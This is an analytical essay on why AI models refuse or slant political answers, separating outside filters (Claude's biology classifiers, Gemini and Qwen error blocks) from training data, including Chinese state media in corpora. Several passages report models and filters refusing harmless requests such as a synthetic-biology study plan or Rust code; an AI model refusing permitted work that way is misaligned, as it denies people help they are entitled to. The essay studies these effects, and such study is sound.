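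The Oversight Board says it could not determine the cause. It lists biases in the training data, post-training and companies' concerns about legal risk as possible influences. It also suggests that weak associations in the training data may explain some of the differences, while post-training more likely explains the most consistent behaviour. That is plausible, but a strong association in the pretraining text could also make a model refuse every time. The Board could not test its suggestion because it had no pair of models that differed only in their data.

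## Refusals that come from outside the trained model

An external filter can block a request that the model would have answered. Such filters often contain classifiers with their own training data, but changing the language model's data would not change the filters' decisions. Comparing finished products may therefore measure differences between their filters rather than between their models.

### Claude's biology classifiers

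Zhang and colleagues gave twelve models from four American companies requests that force a choice between two values, and kept 43,960 on which the models' answers differed sharply. Claude Opus 4 refused requests about biological risks outright far more often than requests on other topics. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a constitutional classifier, a filter Anthropic had placed around the model. Such filters monitor inputs and outputs for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*. They also block harmless requests, such as one from Zhang and colleagues' study that asked only for a plan for learning synthetic biology.

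The attribution is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues did not run Opus 4 without the classifier. They compared it with Claude Sonnet 4, a different model that may have had different training data. Training can also make a larger model refuse more than a smaller one. When a user asked for code with "unsafe" types, an ordinary feature of the programming language Rust, the larger models refused and the smaller ones answered. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training caused this difference.

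A later case shows the effect of a filter more directly. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 to reduce false alarms, which cut biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anyone who tested Fable 5 on biology in both July and September would probably have recorded a steep fall in refusals under the same model name.

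Filters can also change which model answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a flagged request to Fable 5 went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Through the API, the developer interface, the same flag produced a refusal. On flagged requests, a tester using Claude Code would have measured Opus 4.8 and a tester using the API would have measured the filter, while both believed they were measuring Fable 5.

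The result can depend on things the user didn't type. For Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the classifiers also read the user's files, stored memory and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anthropic adds that it is starting to consider how much it trusts the user's account. Two people could therefore send the same request to the same trained model and get different replies.

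### Error messages from Gemini and Qwen

The form of a refusal gives some indication of where it came from. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. About 3.3% of the 156,486 replies were refusals, which they sorted into three types:

- An error refusal is an error message from the API or application in place of a reply.
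- A canned refusal is a fixed sentence that comes back for many different people.
- A generated refusal is any other refusal, usually in wording that varies from reply to reply.

Noels and colleagues assume that refusals returned as errors or canned messages come from filters, and that refusals the model generates come from fine-tuning. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, gave canned refusals, as did Baidu's Wenxiaoyan on rare occasions. Every model generated some refusals.

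Noels and colleagues tested Gemini twice, once with its optional safety filters off and once with them at their default level. The default version refused much more often, especially about people from the United States and other developed countries, and returned far more error messages. They call it "Gemini (UI)" because people who use the app cannot change the filters, but they queried it through the API and did not test the app itself. They also used an experimental Gemini model with the filters off and Gemini 1.5 Pro with them on, so the difference in refusal rates reflects both the filters and the change of model. The error messages are better evidence of the filters' effect, because a refusal written by the model does not produce an API error.

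The other two types, canned and generated refusals, are harder to interpret. A canned refusal can come from fine-tuning data, because a model that has learned from thousands of identical refusals may repeat the sentence exactly. Some responses labelled as generated refusals were not refusals. For example, the judge model gave that label to a reply in which Gemini said there were two prominent people called Michael Collins.

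Alibaba's cloud service applies a platform block to its Qwen models. Every request to the service passes through a moderation layer that customers do not have to switch on, according to Qwen Cloud's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities*. If the layer blocks something, the customer receives the error code "data_inspection_failed" and a message that the input or output may contain inappropriate content. The Chinese version of Alibaba Cloud's error code list attributes the block to a "green net" that intercepts suspected sensitive content.

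If the error message refers to the output rather than the input, the model had already written something and the platform withheld it. In a sample from Alibaba Cloud's guide to an additional guardrail service, a user asks qwen-plus for a plan to rob a bank, and the error message refers to the output. Counting this as the model's refusal could be wrong, because the model may have written the plan, although the withheld text might itself have been a refusal that mentioned robbery.

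### An audit from twelve countries

If filters differ by region, users of the same model could get different answers in different countries. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues looked for such differences in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, an audit presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They wrote 1,118 questions and statements about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and unsafe subjects such as bomb-making, and translated them into 13 languages. They sent selections of these to 15 models and collected more than 700,000 replies. For the eight models available online, they routed the requests through 12 countries.

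In the study, outright refusals counted as "hard moderation", while evasion, omissions, heavy disclaimers, false information and moral objections counted as "soft moderation". The combined rates were 70.0% for generally unsafe subjects, 52.8% for hate speech, 42.5% for sexuality, 17.1% for politics and 13.3% for religion. Chinese models moderated politics and religion more than the other models did.

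Although the moderation rate for hate speech was about half, the models refused outright in only 8.5% of cases, compared with 21.8% for sexuality. Many of the prompts were opinions rather than questions, and the most common kind of soft moderation was an ethical objection. For example, when someone wrote that anorexia was great, Gemini engaged with the subject and took a stance, disagreeing and calling it a serious illness. The measurements also depended heavily on which system judged the replies. Lipphardt and colleagues' own classifier found soft moderation in 53.9% of replies, while two general-purpose models found it in 15.7% and 16.7%.

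Rates also varied by language. Zulu prompts had the highest combined rate of outright refusals and soft moderation, 33.8%, compared with 27.6% for German and 22.4% for Portuguese. German prompts drew the most outright refusals, 13.3% against about 9% for Zulu, but Zulu prompts drew more soft moderation, 24.9% against 14.3% for German. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that the models respond more cautiously in Zulu because their training data contained little of it. They also suggest that the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may break harmless Zulu words into pieces that resemble forbidden ones. No experiment supports either explanation, and the judges may simply make more mistakes in Zulu.

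This gap between German and Zulu is a difference between languages, although the abstract describes it as variation "across locations". A model can detect the language from the request itself, so training data could explain the gap.

The results for location itself are less clear. Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%. But Lipphardt and colleagues could reach only DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2 from Russia. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest moderation rate of any model in the audit, and GPT-4.1, which had the lowest, was unavailable there. This mix of models alone could explain Russia's high rate. Only DeepSeek was available from Cuba and Iran.

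Comparing one model across countries avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics more than 50% of the time when the requests came from India, about 35% when they came from Germany and about 29% when they came from Brazil.

If location alone caused such a difference, the model's weights could not explain it by themselves, because a language model receives only the text in its prompt, not the user's internet address. The company would have to be using a regional filter, serving different versions of the model in different countries, or adding the location to the prompt. The model's training would still matter only in the last case, because the model would have had to learn to treat the places differently. Lipphardt and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 on their own servers and found that adding a location to the prompt made no significant difference, but they tried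 this with only one model.

Location alone probably did not cause the Gemini gap. Lipphardt and colleagues sent each query only once. Each set contained ten fixed statements and up to ten chosen at random, so the statements may have differed between countries. They also compared many combinations of model, subject and country, and some large gaps would turn up by chance. Repeating the same statements from India and Brazil on the same day would settle most of these doubts.

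### Refusals that change from one week to the next

Changes over time can also reveal a filter or a new policy. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called AI Watchman. Every two weeks, it prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the same versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. It also sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier for harmful content.

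Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek refused 30.9% of pages on topics that are sensitive in China, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. The moderation endpoint flagged 2.4% of all pages, mostly for violence. One page flagged for violence was a biography of Joe Biden that described the car accident in which his first wife and daughter died. A chatbot that uses the endpoint as a filter could withhold that biography regardless of how its model had learned to answer.

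GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image jumped from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025. At the start of September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion jumped from 0% to 20%, and about a week later GPT-4.1's reached 30%. Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion medication at the time, and Dai and colleagues say OpenAI may have changed its policy in response.

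These percentages are based on few pages. Dai and colleagues collected at most ten pages per topic, so the rise for Israel is about four pages. The rise in GPT-5's abortion refusals came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". A model can also answer a request one day and refuse it the next by chance, and GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent results for 173 pages.

To check the abortion result, Dai and colleagues sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it in the other 12 runs. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs. At that rate, a single run would show no refusal a quarter of the time. These tests make it likely that refusals did increase,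 but Dai and colleagues had no repeated runs from before the change for comparison.

A real increase can still have several causes. The case for a new policy, carried out through a filter or standing instructions, is strongest in the following circumstances:

- The company keeps a fixed version of the model in service while refusals change.
- Several of its models change at once, and on the same narrow topic.
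- Error messages replace ordinary replies.

Retraining is a more likely explanation when refusals change across many unrelated topics and their wording changes too. This happened between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, when refusals became rarer and Dai and colleagues needed an almost entirely new list of phrases to detect them. A company can also retrain a model without renaming it, by replacing the weights behind an API. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat the Wikipedia page on Taiwan. By April, it wrote that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. The API version served that summer was labelled 0324, which suggests a release on 24 March, so the new reply may have come from a newly trained model.

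The rise in GPT-4.1's refusals for Israel does not fit a filter shared by all of OpenAI's models, because neither GPT-5 nor the moderation endpoint changed. GPT-4.1 also refused only in ordinary sentences. New weights, new instructions for that model or chance could explain the rise, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns may not reflect a policy. The timing of news events is weak evidence for any explanation, because with 52 categories under observation, some jump is likely to fall close to a relevant story.

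### Checks that separate the layers

Running a model's published weights on one's own computer is the most informative check, because the company's filters cannot affect the answers there. Lipphardt and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-V3. Soft moderation was 26.8% through the company's API and 23.2% on their own servers, while outright refusals hardly differed (3.5% and 4%). These detailed results show more moderation through the API, although the paper's abstract and conclusion say the opposite. The gap was much larger for statements about religion in China, at 41.4% through the API and about 24% on their servers.

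Filters do not seem to explain all of the difference between Chinese and other models. Across all the statements about China, three Chinese models running locally had a moderation rate of 36%, compared with 22% for the other local models. Online, the rates were 47% for DeepSeek and 20% for the other models. The gap was about 14 points without company software and 27 points with it. This comparison is rough because the local and online groups contain different models. Still, it fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that small open-weight models also refused more requests about China. The local version of Qwen 3 even answered a request about the persecution of Uyghurs by defending government policy, which no platform filter could have inserted.

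Local and online versions of a model can differ in other ways, such as how random their replies are, so a careful test would use the same settings and system prompt for both.

When a company keeps a model's weights secret, a researcher can compare the model's responses across several hosts. Claude models are available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. If one host refuses a request and another answers it repeatedly, the weights are an unlikely cause. But if every host refuses, that doesn't prove the model learned to refuse, because the developer's classifier may run on all of them. Hosts may also add their own filters, like the ones the Oversight Board switched off in its study of political speech.

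Comparing an app with the API can expose further layers, such as the app's standing instructions. Dai and colleagues estimated the ChatGPT app's refusals without testing it directly. They counted a page as refused if either the GPT model or the moderation endpoint rejected it, which assumes that the app combines the two in this way. Researchers tested Pan and Xu's models, and many others, only through a company's own service, so much of the evidence on political refusals may also include refusals that came from outside the model.

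Blank replies and standard error messages also help identify refusals from outside the model. Anthropic gives classifier blocks a special "refusal" marker, returns an error code for failed input checks, and delivers the model's own refusals as ordinary text. The marker is less conclusive for Fable 5 because the model's own refusals can carry it too, though a separate field names the classifier responsible, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*. Other companies' messages are less specific. DeepSeek returns "Content Exists Risk", and GPT-5 sometimes returns "Invalid prompt" with a note about safety. DeepSeek was inconsistent on only seven pages in English and three in Chinese. A fixed filter would be this consistent, but a model with a firmly learned refusal could be too.

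Outside interference can weaken a model's answers without producing an error message. In June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison described a safeguard, hidden from users, that made Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing frontier language models. After protests, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. A tester who looked only for error messages would have attributed those weaker answers to the model itself.

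Response speed is poor evidence that a refusal came from outside the model. Lipphardt and colleagues found that moderated replies took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 6.0 for others, and suggest that filters may act early. But the moderated replies were also shorter, with a median of 398 characters compared with 906, and a model takes less time to write a short reply. The difference in length is enough to explain the difference in speed.

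Repeating requests on several dates can separate lasting differences from chance and show when a change began, but it is expensive at scale. One run of AI Watchman on GPT-5 cost between $150 and $210, so 100 repetitions of the full set on a single date would cost at least $15,000. A cheaper design would repeat a small, fixed set of sensitive and neutral pages many times on every date, starting before anything has changed, and use the full set only to detect new topics.

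## Chinese state media in training corpora

Chinese models treated China differently even when researchers ran them without company filters, so at least part of the difference lies in the weights. One possible source is the Chinese government's own writing, which fills newspapers, official websites and the many pages that copy from them. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested whether such text makes models more favourable to the government. Their paper, *State media control influences large language models*, reports six linked studies and appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

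Most of the models in these studies come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Chinese regulators do not control how those companies filter a corpus or write example refusals, so researchers can use their models to study Chinese state text separately from China's rules for developers. However, the studies measure stance rather than refusal, and in two of them Waight and colleagues excluded the prompts that a model refused to answer.

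### State-written text in a public corpus

The first study searched CulturaX, a public corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens that its creators built from Common Crawl. To recognise state-written text, Waight and colleagues needed examples of it, and they used two collections:

- 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. Both party newspapers and commercial ones printed them.
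- 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Alibaba developed it, reportedly together with the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

They call this material "state-coordinated media". To compare a web page with an article, they listed every run of five consecutive words in each and scored the overlap between the two lists from 0 to 1, counting 0.2 or more as a match. The threshold is low because a web page also contains menus, advertisements and other articles. Two research assistants checked a sample by hand. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant thought 85.6% involved copying, and the other 94.8%.

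About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. The rate was higher, from 3.28% to 23.98%, among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, such as Xi Jinping or the National People's Congress. Documents about football and the weather stayed close to the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues note that the 1.64% share for state text is about 41 times the share of documents from the Chinese Wikipedia site. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because it counts state text wherever someone copied it but counts Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia. They also matched Wikipedia articles by the five-word method, which is fairer, and found them in 0.13% of documents, making state text about 12 times as common.

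Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news site. The true share is probably higher, because the list of sites was incomplete, but much of the text evidently reached the corpus through other people's pages. Blocking every site on the list would have left nearly nine-tenths of the matching documents in the corpus, so removing the text would require comparing the documents themselves.

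Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state article, so a match rate of 24% for documents does not mean that 24% of the words came from state media. On the other hand, the method misses state influence that leaves no matching text, such as a reporter's decision to drop a story. Waight and colleagues also tried a broader sample of state media, with 7.2 million articles from the Xinhua news agency and transcripts of the main evening television news. They found higher match rates and the same political pattern.

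### Reciting state media from memory

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their corpora secret, so the second study looked for traces of state media in their models' output. A model can sometimes continue a passage almost word for word if the passage appeared many times in its training data.

Waight and colleagues used a statistical method to select 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were most typical of state-coordinated media, and another 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and set it to choose the most probable continuation. They counted how many characters had to be added, deleted or replaced to turn the model's continuation into the real ending. If the count was less than 40% of the length of the longer of the two, they treated the phrase as memorised.

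The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. They completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary web phrases. A stricter limit of 20% roughly halved the rates. The models also refused slightly more often on state phrases, with an average of 63 refusals per model compared with 40 for web phrases.

Waight and colleagues tested whether models complete slogans because the slogans are easy to guess. They looked up each ten-word opening in about 9.5 million CulturaX documents and recorded how it continued. They found only one continuation for 44% of the web openings and about 6% of the state openings. Many of the web phrases with a single continuation seem to have been standard disclaimers and copyright notices. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, yet the models completed them at least as often as the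 web phrases.

Slogans are widely quoted, however, so a model could have learned them from an essay or a foreign news report. Waight and colleagues therefore also tested longer passages. They took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half. The five models produced 50 successful completions of 37 different passages, 26 of them by Claude 3 Opus.

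These longer passages are better evidence of training on complete articles, but some are less distinctive than they look. Four of the five models completed a telegram in which Xi offered condolences to Vladimir Putin after a fire on an airliner in Moscow. Two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, also completed his telegram to Lebanon's president after the explosion in Beirut. The two telegrams use nearly the same words, so a model that had learned the formula could finish either one. Three models completed a report on a 2015 interest rate cut with both new rates correct. Those numbers can't come from a formula, but newspapers that wrote their own reports would have printed them too.

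The test makes it very likely that all five models learned from Chinese state text or close copies of it. It does not show how much of that text their corpora contained. A rate of 10% for selected phrases is not an estimate of state media's share of the corpus, because larger models memorise more and any model memorises repeated text more easily.

### Training a model on scripted news

Text can be present in a corpus without affecting a model's answers. To measure an effect, Waight and colleagues ran a retraining experiment. They could not afford to train many large models from scratch, so they took Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining. Three copies of the model each received 64,000 examples from a different corpus:

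- Scripted news, whose wording the government had directed.
- Other articles from state-controlled newspapers, similar to the scripted ones in topic, year and length but not written from a script.
- Chinese web pages of similar length from CulturaX, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated media.

The researchers fine-tuned all three copies and the original model on the same 6,706 example answers, mostly in English, so that each could answer questions. They then asked every model 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China for each question. If the extra pretraining had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen the copy's answer about half the time.

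After retraining on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of the comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. Retraining on the other two corpora also made answers more favourable, but by less.

Llama 2's Chinese was so limited that training on almost any Chinese text might have changed its answers. The comparison copy trained on web pages shows how much change to expect from Chinese text in general, and the one trained on unscripted news does the same for Chinese newspapers covering similar subjects. The extra effect of scripted news is therefore hard to attribute to language or subject alone. It probably understates the effect of state control as a whole, since the state also controls the newspapers in the comparison group. However, the two sets of news were matched only roughly, on topics as broad as "local politics", so the scripted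 articles may still have covered more flattering events.

The answers to two of the questions, translated from Chinese and shortened here, show how the models differed at the end of training.

| Extra pretraining | Is China an autocracy? | Are local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds power | To a certain extent |
| Web pages | Yes, the Communist Party leads the government | Yes, and voting is free |
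| Unscripted news | No, the system is a hybrid | Yes, but there are problems, such as government approval of candidates |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

The answers to the first question follow the overall pattern, but those to the second don't quite fit it, because the model trained on ordinary web pages produced more praise for the elections than the model trained on unscripted news did.

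Win rates show how often an answer became more favourable but not by how much. When GPT-4o instead rated each answer on its own, scripted news still had the largest effect. The main result also held for Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, but it weakened when Waight and colleagues translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese, which moved the retrained models closer to the original model. These were general-purpose examples, so even post-training that isn't aimed at politics may reduce what a model picks up from state media.

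#### Effects in other languages

Waight and colleagues took the model trained on scripted news and asked it the same questions about China in seven other languages. The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. These languages share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in English also became more favourable, but by less than answers in Chinese.

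Pan and Xu argue that censored Chinese text should cause more refusals in Chinese than in English. In the Llama experiment, Chinese pretraining text had its strongest effect in Chinese, although some of the effect carried over to other languages. This result supports part of their assumption, at least for stance and for pretraining text. It provides little evidence about example refusals in fine-tuning.

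#### How far the experiment resembles real training

In the referees' reports that *Nature* published with the article, one anonymous referee argued that the experiment does not reflect how companies train models. The referee wrote that a commercial corpus mixes state media with neutral and critical text, while this small model learned almost entirely from propaganda and so was bound to imitate it.

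Waight and colleagues replied that state text makes up more than a small fraction of CulturaX's content on sensitive political subjects. They also pointed out that they had used unscripted news and web pages, and that the fine-tuning came after the training on state media, so propaganda was not the last material the model was trained on. But they agreed that nobody outside the companies can reproduce commercial training.

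The first reply is somewhat persuasive, given match rates of up to 24%. The second does not really answer the objection, because each copy of the model learned from only one corpus, and the corpus for the copy in question was entirely scripted. The article also acknowledges that text seen late in training tends to influence models more, which would enlarge the effect. A better test would keep the total amount of Chinese text fixed and vary the scripted share from 0% to 25%. The experiment shows that state media can shift a model's stance, but the shift in a commercial model could be very different in size.

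### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from state media in a similar way, they should be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this prediction in their fourth study. In November 2023, they asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing the original language of either.

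The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries. On some questions about other countries, most assistants preferred the answer originally written in Chinese, while on others most preferred the one originally written in English. The language of the question therefore seems to affect these answers too, but not in a consistent direction.

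Waight and colleagues then extended the test to four models and 828 questions about six countries, with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus as judges. On questions about China, the judges rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Adjusting for the judges' errors with a sample of human labels barely changed the results.

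The gap was wider for the larger model from each company. This partly eases the worry about the retraining experiment, because an effect limited to small models would have shrunk in the larger ones. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear preference for answers about the United States or Britain. Chinese state media often defend other authoritarian governments, so we would expect this pattern if the models had learned from those media.

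The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with ones people had actually asked, in case the first set was unusually likely to produce a gap. Most came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers held with ChatGPT, and 130 came from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese.

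Waight and colleagues estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. About half of those were requests to write something, such as a school essay, and about 30% were requests for information or opinions, such as "How do you evaluate Li Keqiang?" A slanted essay may matter more than a slanted answer because the user may share it under their own name.

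Waight and colleagues also put their questions to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China in 99% of cases, in both English and Chinese. This difference between companies is much more consistent than the difference between languages within one American model. A larger share of Chinese state media in DeepSeek's corpus might explain some of the gap between companies. But DeepSeek was almost as favourable in English as in Chinese by this measure, whereas the Llama experiment suggests that pretraining text would have a weaker effect in English. Post-training, or an instruction that applies in every language, fits that pattern better.

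### From China to 37 other countries

Other governments control their media too, so the sixth study tested for the same pattern elsewhere. It covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkey, Poland and Sweden, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Most text in these languages probably comes from inside the country, so local media control should strongly influence it. Spanish would not qualify, because a Spanish corpus mixes the media of many countries.

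Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the two Claude models about each country in English and in its own language. They compared the results with press freedom scores from Reporters Without Borders. Where the press was less free, the models were more likely to be favourable to the country when asked in its own language than in English. Where the press was freest, the models answered similarly in both languages or were slightly more critical in the local one.

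Several checks support this result:

- Five other measures of media freedom gave similar results, although the link with a government's technical ability to censor was weaker.
- Replacing English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language made little difference, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.
- Questions about the United States did not produce the same pattern, so the models were not simply more positive about everything in those languages. Languages from countries with less press freedom did show some extra favour towards China.

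The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with Claude. Waight and colleagues suggest this is because Claude tends to avoid discussing political figures. If so, caution learned in post-training can hide a difference in stance that comes from pretraining.

This study is observational, and press freedom is correlated with many other things. Only six of the countries fall into the worst press-freedom category, including Tajikistan and Turkmenistan, whose languages have relatively little text online. A model may write blander and therefore more flattering answers in a language it knows less well. Waight and colleagues excluded languages that GPT-4o translated badly, but none of their reported checks adjusts for the amount of text in each language.

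A smaller study of childhood vaccines suggests that ordinary public institutions can influence models in the same way. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus when a child should receive particular doses, using the main languages of 59 countries. The most common answer in every language was the American schedule. When a country's schedule for a dose differed from the American one, the models were more likely to give the local answer if the country had a larger share of the language's speakers. GPT-4o's estimated rate of local answers rose from about 8% for a country with 60% of the speakers to about 17% for one with 98%. Parents who ask in different languages may therefore get different medical advice, and many will get another country's advice.

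All these figures describe older models. Waight and colleagues report repeating the second, fourth and sixth studies with the newest models available at publication, and present the results on a companion website. The article gives no figures for the newer models, so it doesn't show whether the gap between languages has grown or shrunk. The researchers also warn that a company could remove the gap without removing state media's influence, for example by translating every question into English before the model answers.

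### State control or Chinese public opinion?

People who write in Chinese may describe China more favourably than people who write in English, with or without instructions from the government. A model trained on their writing would then describe China more favourably in Chinese even if state media did not exist.

The comparison between countries is evidence that patriotism alone doesn't explain the pattern. If models were only copying people's praise for their own countries, they should answer favourably about Sweden in Swedish and about Finland in Finnish, but they showed no such tendency for the countries with the freest press. The Llama experiment is also evidence against this explanation, because scripted news had a larger effect than ordinary web pages.

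Those web pages still made the model more favourable, even though Waight and colleagues had removed everything that resembled state-coordinated media. Sincere opinion could explain this, but so could state influence that the five-word method cannot detect. People who read official news may repeat its views in their own words, and censors delete many posts that disagree. A researcher could learn more by training another copy of the model on Chinese text from outside the mainland's control, such as Taiwanese newspapers and overseas forums. Language would be the better explanation if that copy became just as favourable. A smaller effect would suggest that conditions on the mainland were responsible, although Taiwanese writers have their own reasons to criticise Beijing.

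A gap between two languages also does not show which one is slanted. *State media control influences LLMs just look at George Washington*, a polemical blog post on flyingpenguin, argues that the tests for Chinese propaganda apply equally to American national narratives in English. This is a reasonable objection to comparing Chinese with English, because unusually hostile English text about China would produce the same gap. It matters less for the Llama experiment, which compares a model with an earlier version of itself in the same language.

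Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state media control fits all the results best. This seems right about the direction of the effect. Its size is much less certain, because the only study that changed the training data used a small model and an extreme mixture, and the studies of commercial models could not change the data.

### Missing text, ignorance and unwillingness

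None of this shows that state media makes a model refuse. News articles seldom contain refusals to discuss their subject, so a model that imitates them should repeat the official account, though it may deflect the question as it does. The scripted-news model's answer on elections resembles Pan and Xu's example of a reply describing internet censorship as lawful management and omitting the Great Firewall. A model can apparently learn to answer this way from pretraining text, without any examples that teach it to avoid the subject.

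Governments also shape a corpus by deleting text. Waight and colleagues treat censorship and state-written news as parts of the same system, but their training experiment only added text, so it could not measure the effect of deletion. The two can reinforce each other. In a hypothetical set of 100 web pages about a protest, 20 repeat a government script, 40 are neutral and 40 are critical. If censors delete 36 of the critical pages, the scripted share rises from 20% to 31% without any new government text.

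If censors delete nearly everything written about a protest, a model may never learn that it happened. The model might then respond that it has no information, or make up an answer, as one model did about the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo. A model might also respond that it has no information because its developer trained it to avoid the subject. Different fine-tuning is the remedy in that case, but a model that never learned about the protest needs the missing text.

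Several tests can help to tell ignorance from unwillingness:

- Supply the missing facts. The researcher pastes a short factual article into the prompt and asks about it. A model that merely lacked the information can now answer, but a model trained to avoid the subject will probably still refuse or leave out the sensitive part.
- Ask indirectly. In a multiple-choice question about why Liu Xiaobo is famous, an ignorant model should do no better than chance over many such questions. A model that refuses direct questions but chooses correctly must know something about him.
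- Measure probabilities. With an open-weight model, the researcher can compare the probability of a true statement with that of a similar false one, without asking the model to write a reply. People who are equally obscure but not censored provide a baseline.
- Test the base model. If it continues a passage about the protest accurately and the finished chatbot refuses, then post-training added the refusal.
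- Retrain lightly. The researcher fine-tunes the model to answer sensitive questions on other subjects. If it then gives correct details about the protest that appeared nowhere in the new examples, the knowledge was already there.

Researchers could also use the memorisation test here, by giving a model the first half of a sentence from a banned text such as Charter 08, the democratic manifesto that Liu helped to write. A correct completion would be good evidence that the text survived in the corpus, but a wrong one would prove little, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

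Comparing a model's answers across languages is less decisive. A model that describes the protest in English but not in Chinese may have learned about it from English pages and failed to carry that knowledge over to Chinese, or its developer may have restricted only the Chinese answers. Giving the model the facts in Chinese would help distinguish these explanations.

Some models will fall between ignorance and unwillingness. If the only surviving pages about a dissident describe him as a convicted criminal, a model trained on them will identify him by name and answer readily, but it will give the government's version. It would pass most tests of willingness and some tests of knowledge. To detect this, a researcher has to ask for facts that appear only in the deleted accounts, such as what the dissident wrote or why his supporters considered the trial unfair.

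The cleanest test of censorship's effect would be to train two models on the same Chinese corpus, one with the critical pages that censors deleted and one without them. Researchers have deliberately removed other kinds of knowledge from corpora, but Waight and colleagues did not try this with political content. This test would be harder than adding scripted news, because researchers would first have to recover the deleted pages.

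## Left and right in the training data of open models

Waight and colleagues could search a public corpus for state-coordinated text, but not the secret training data of the commercial models they tested. A few developers publish both a model and its training text, so outsiders can compare the two. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for left-wing and right-wing views. Its 2026 revision covers Olmo 3.

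Language models usually give left-leaning answers to political questionnaires. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found about the same lean in every model it tested and suggested that the models had all learned from similarly slanted text. Ceron and colleagues set out to measure the slant of the training text itself.

### Three models with largely separate corpora

The study compares Olmo 3 with Falcon 2, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Ceron and colleagues wanted models whose published datasets overlapped as little as possible, because models trained on the same datasets would likely show the same political leanings. This ruled out many open models. Olmo 2, for example, shares seven datasets with SmolLM3.

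Pythia was trained on a corpus called the Pile, and Falcon 2 was trained mainly on one called RefinedWeb. Olmo 3 was trained on Dolma 3 and then, in midtraining, on Dolmino 3. Only the Olmo developers also published their fine-tuning data and the intermediate versions of their model.

RefinedWeb, Dolma 3 and the Pile all include pages from Common Crawl, so the same web page could appear in all three. Common Crawl supplied all of RefinedWeb, much of Dolma 3 and part of the Pile. In addition to RefinedWeb, Falcon 2's developers used books, Reddit posts and multilingual text, which the study did not sample.

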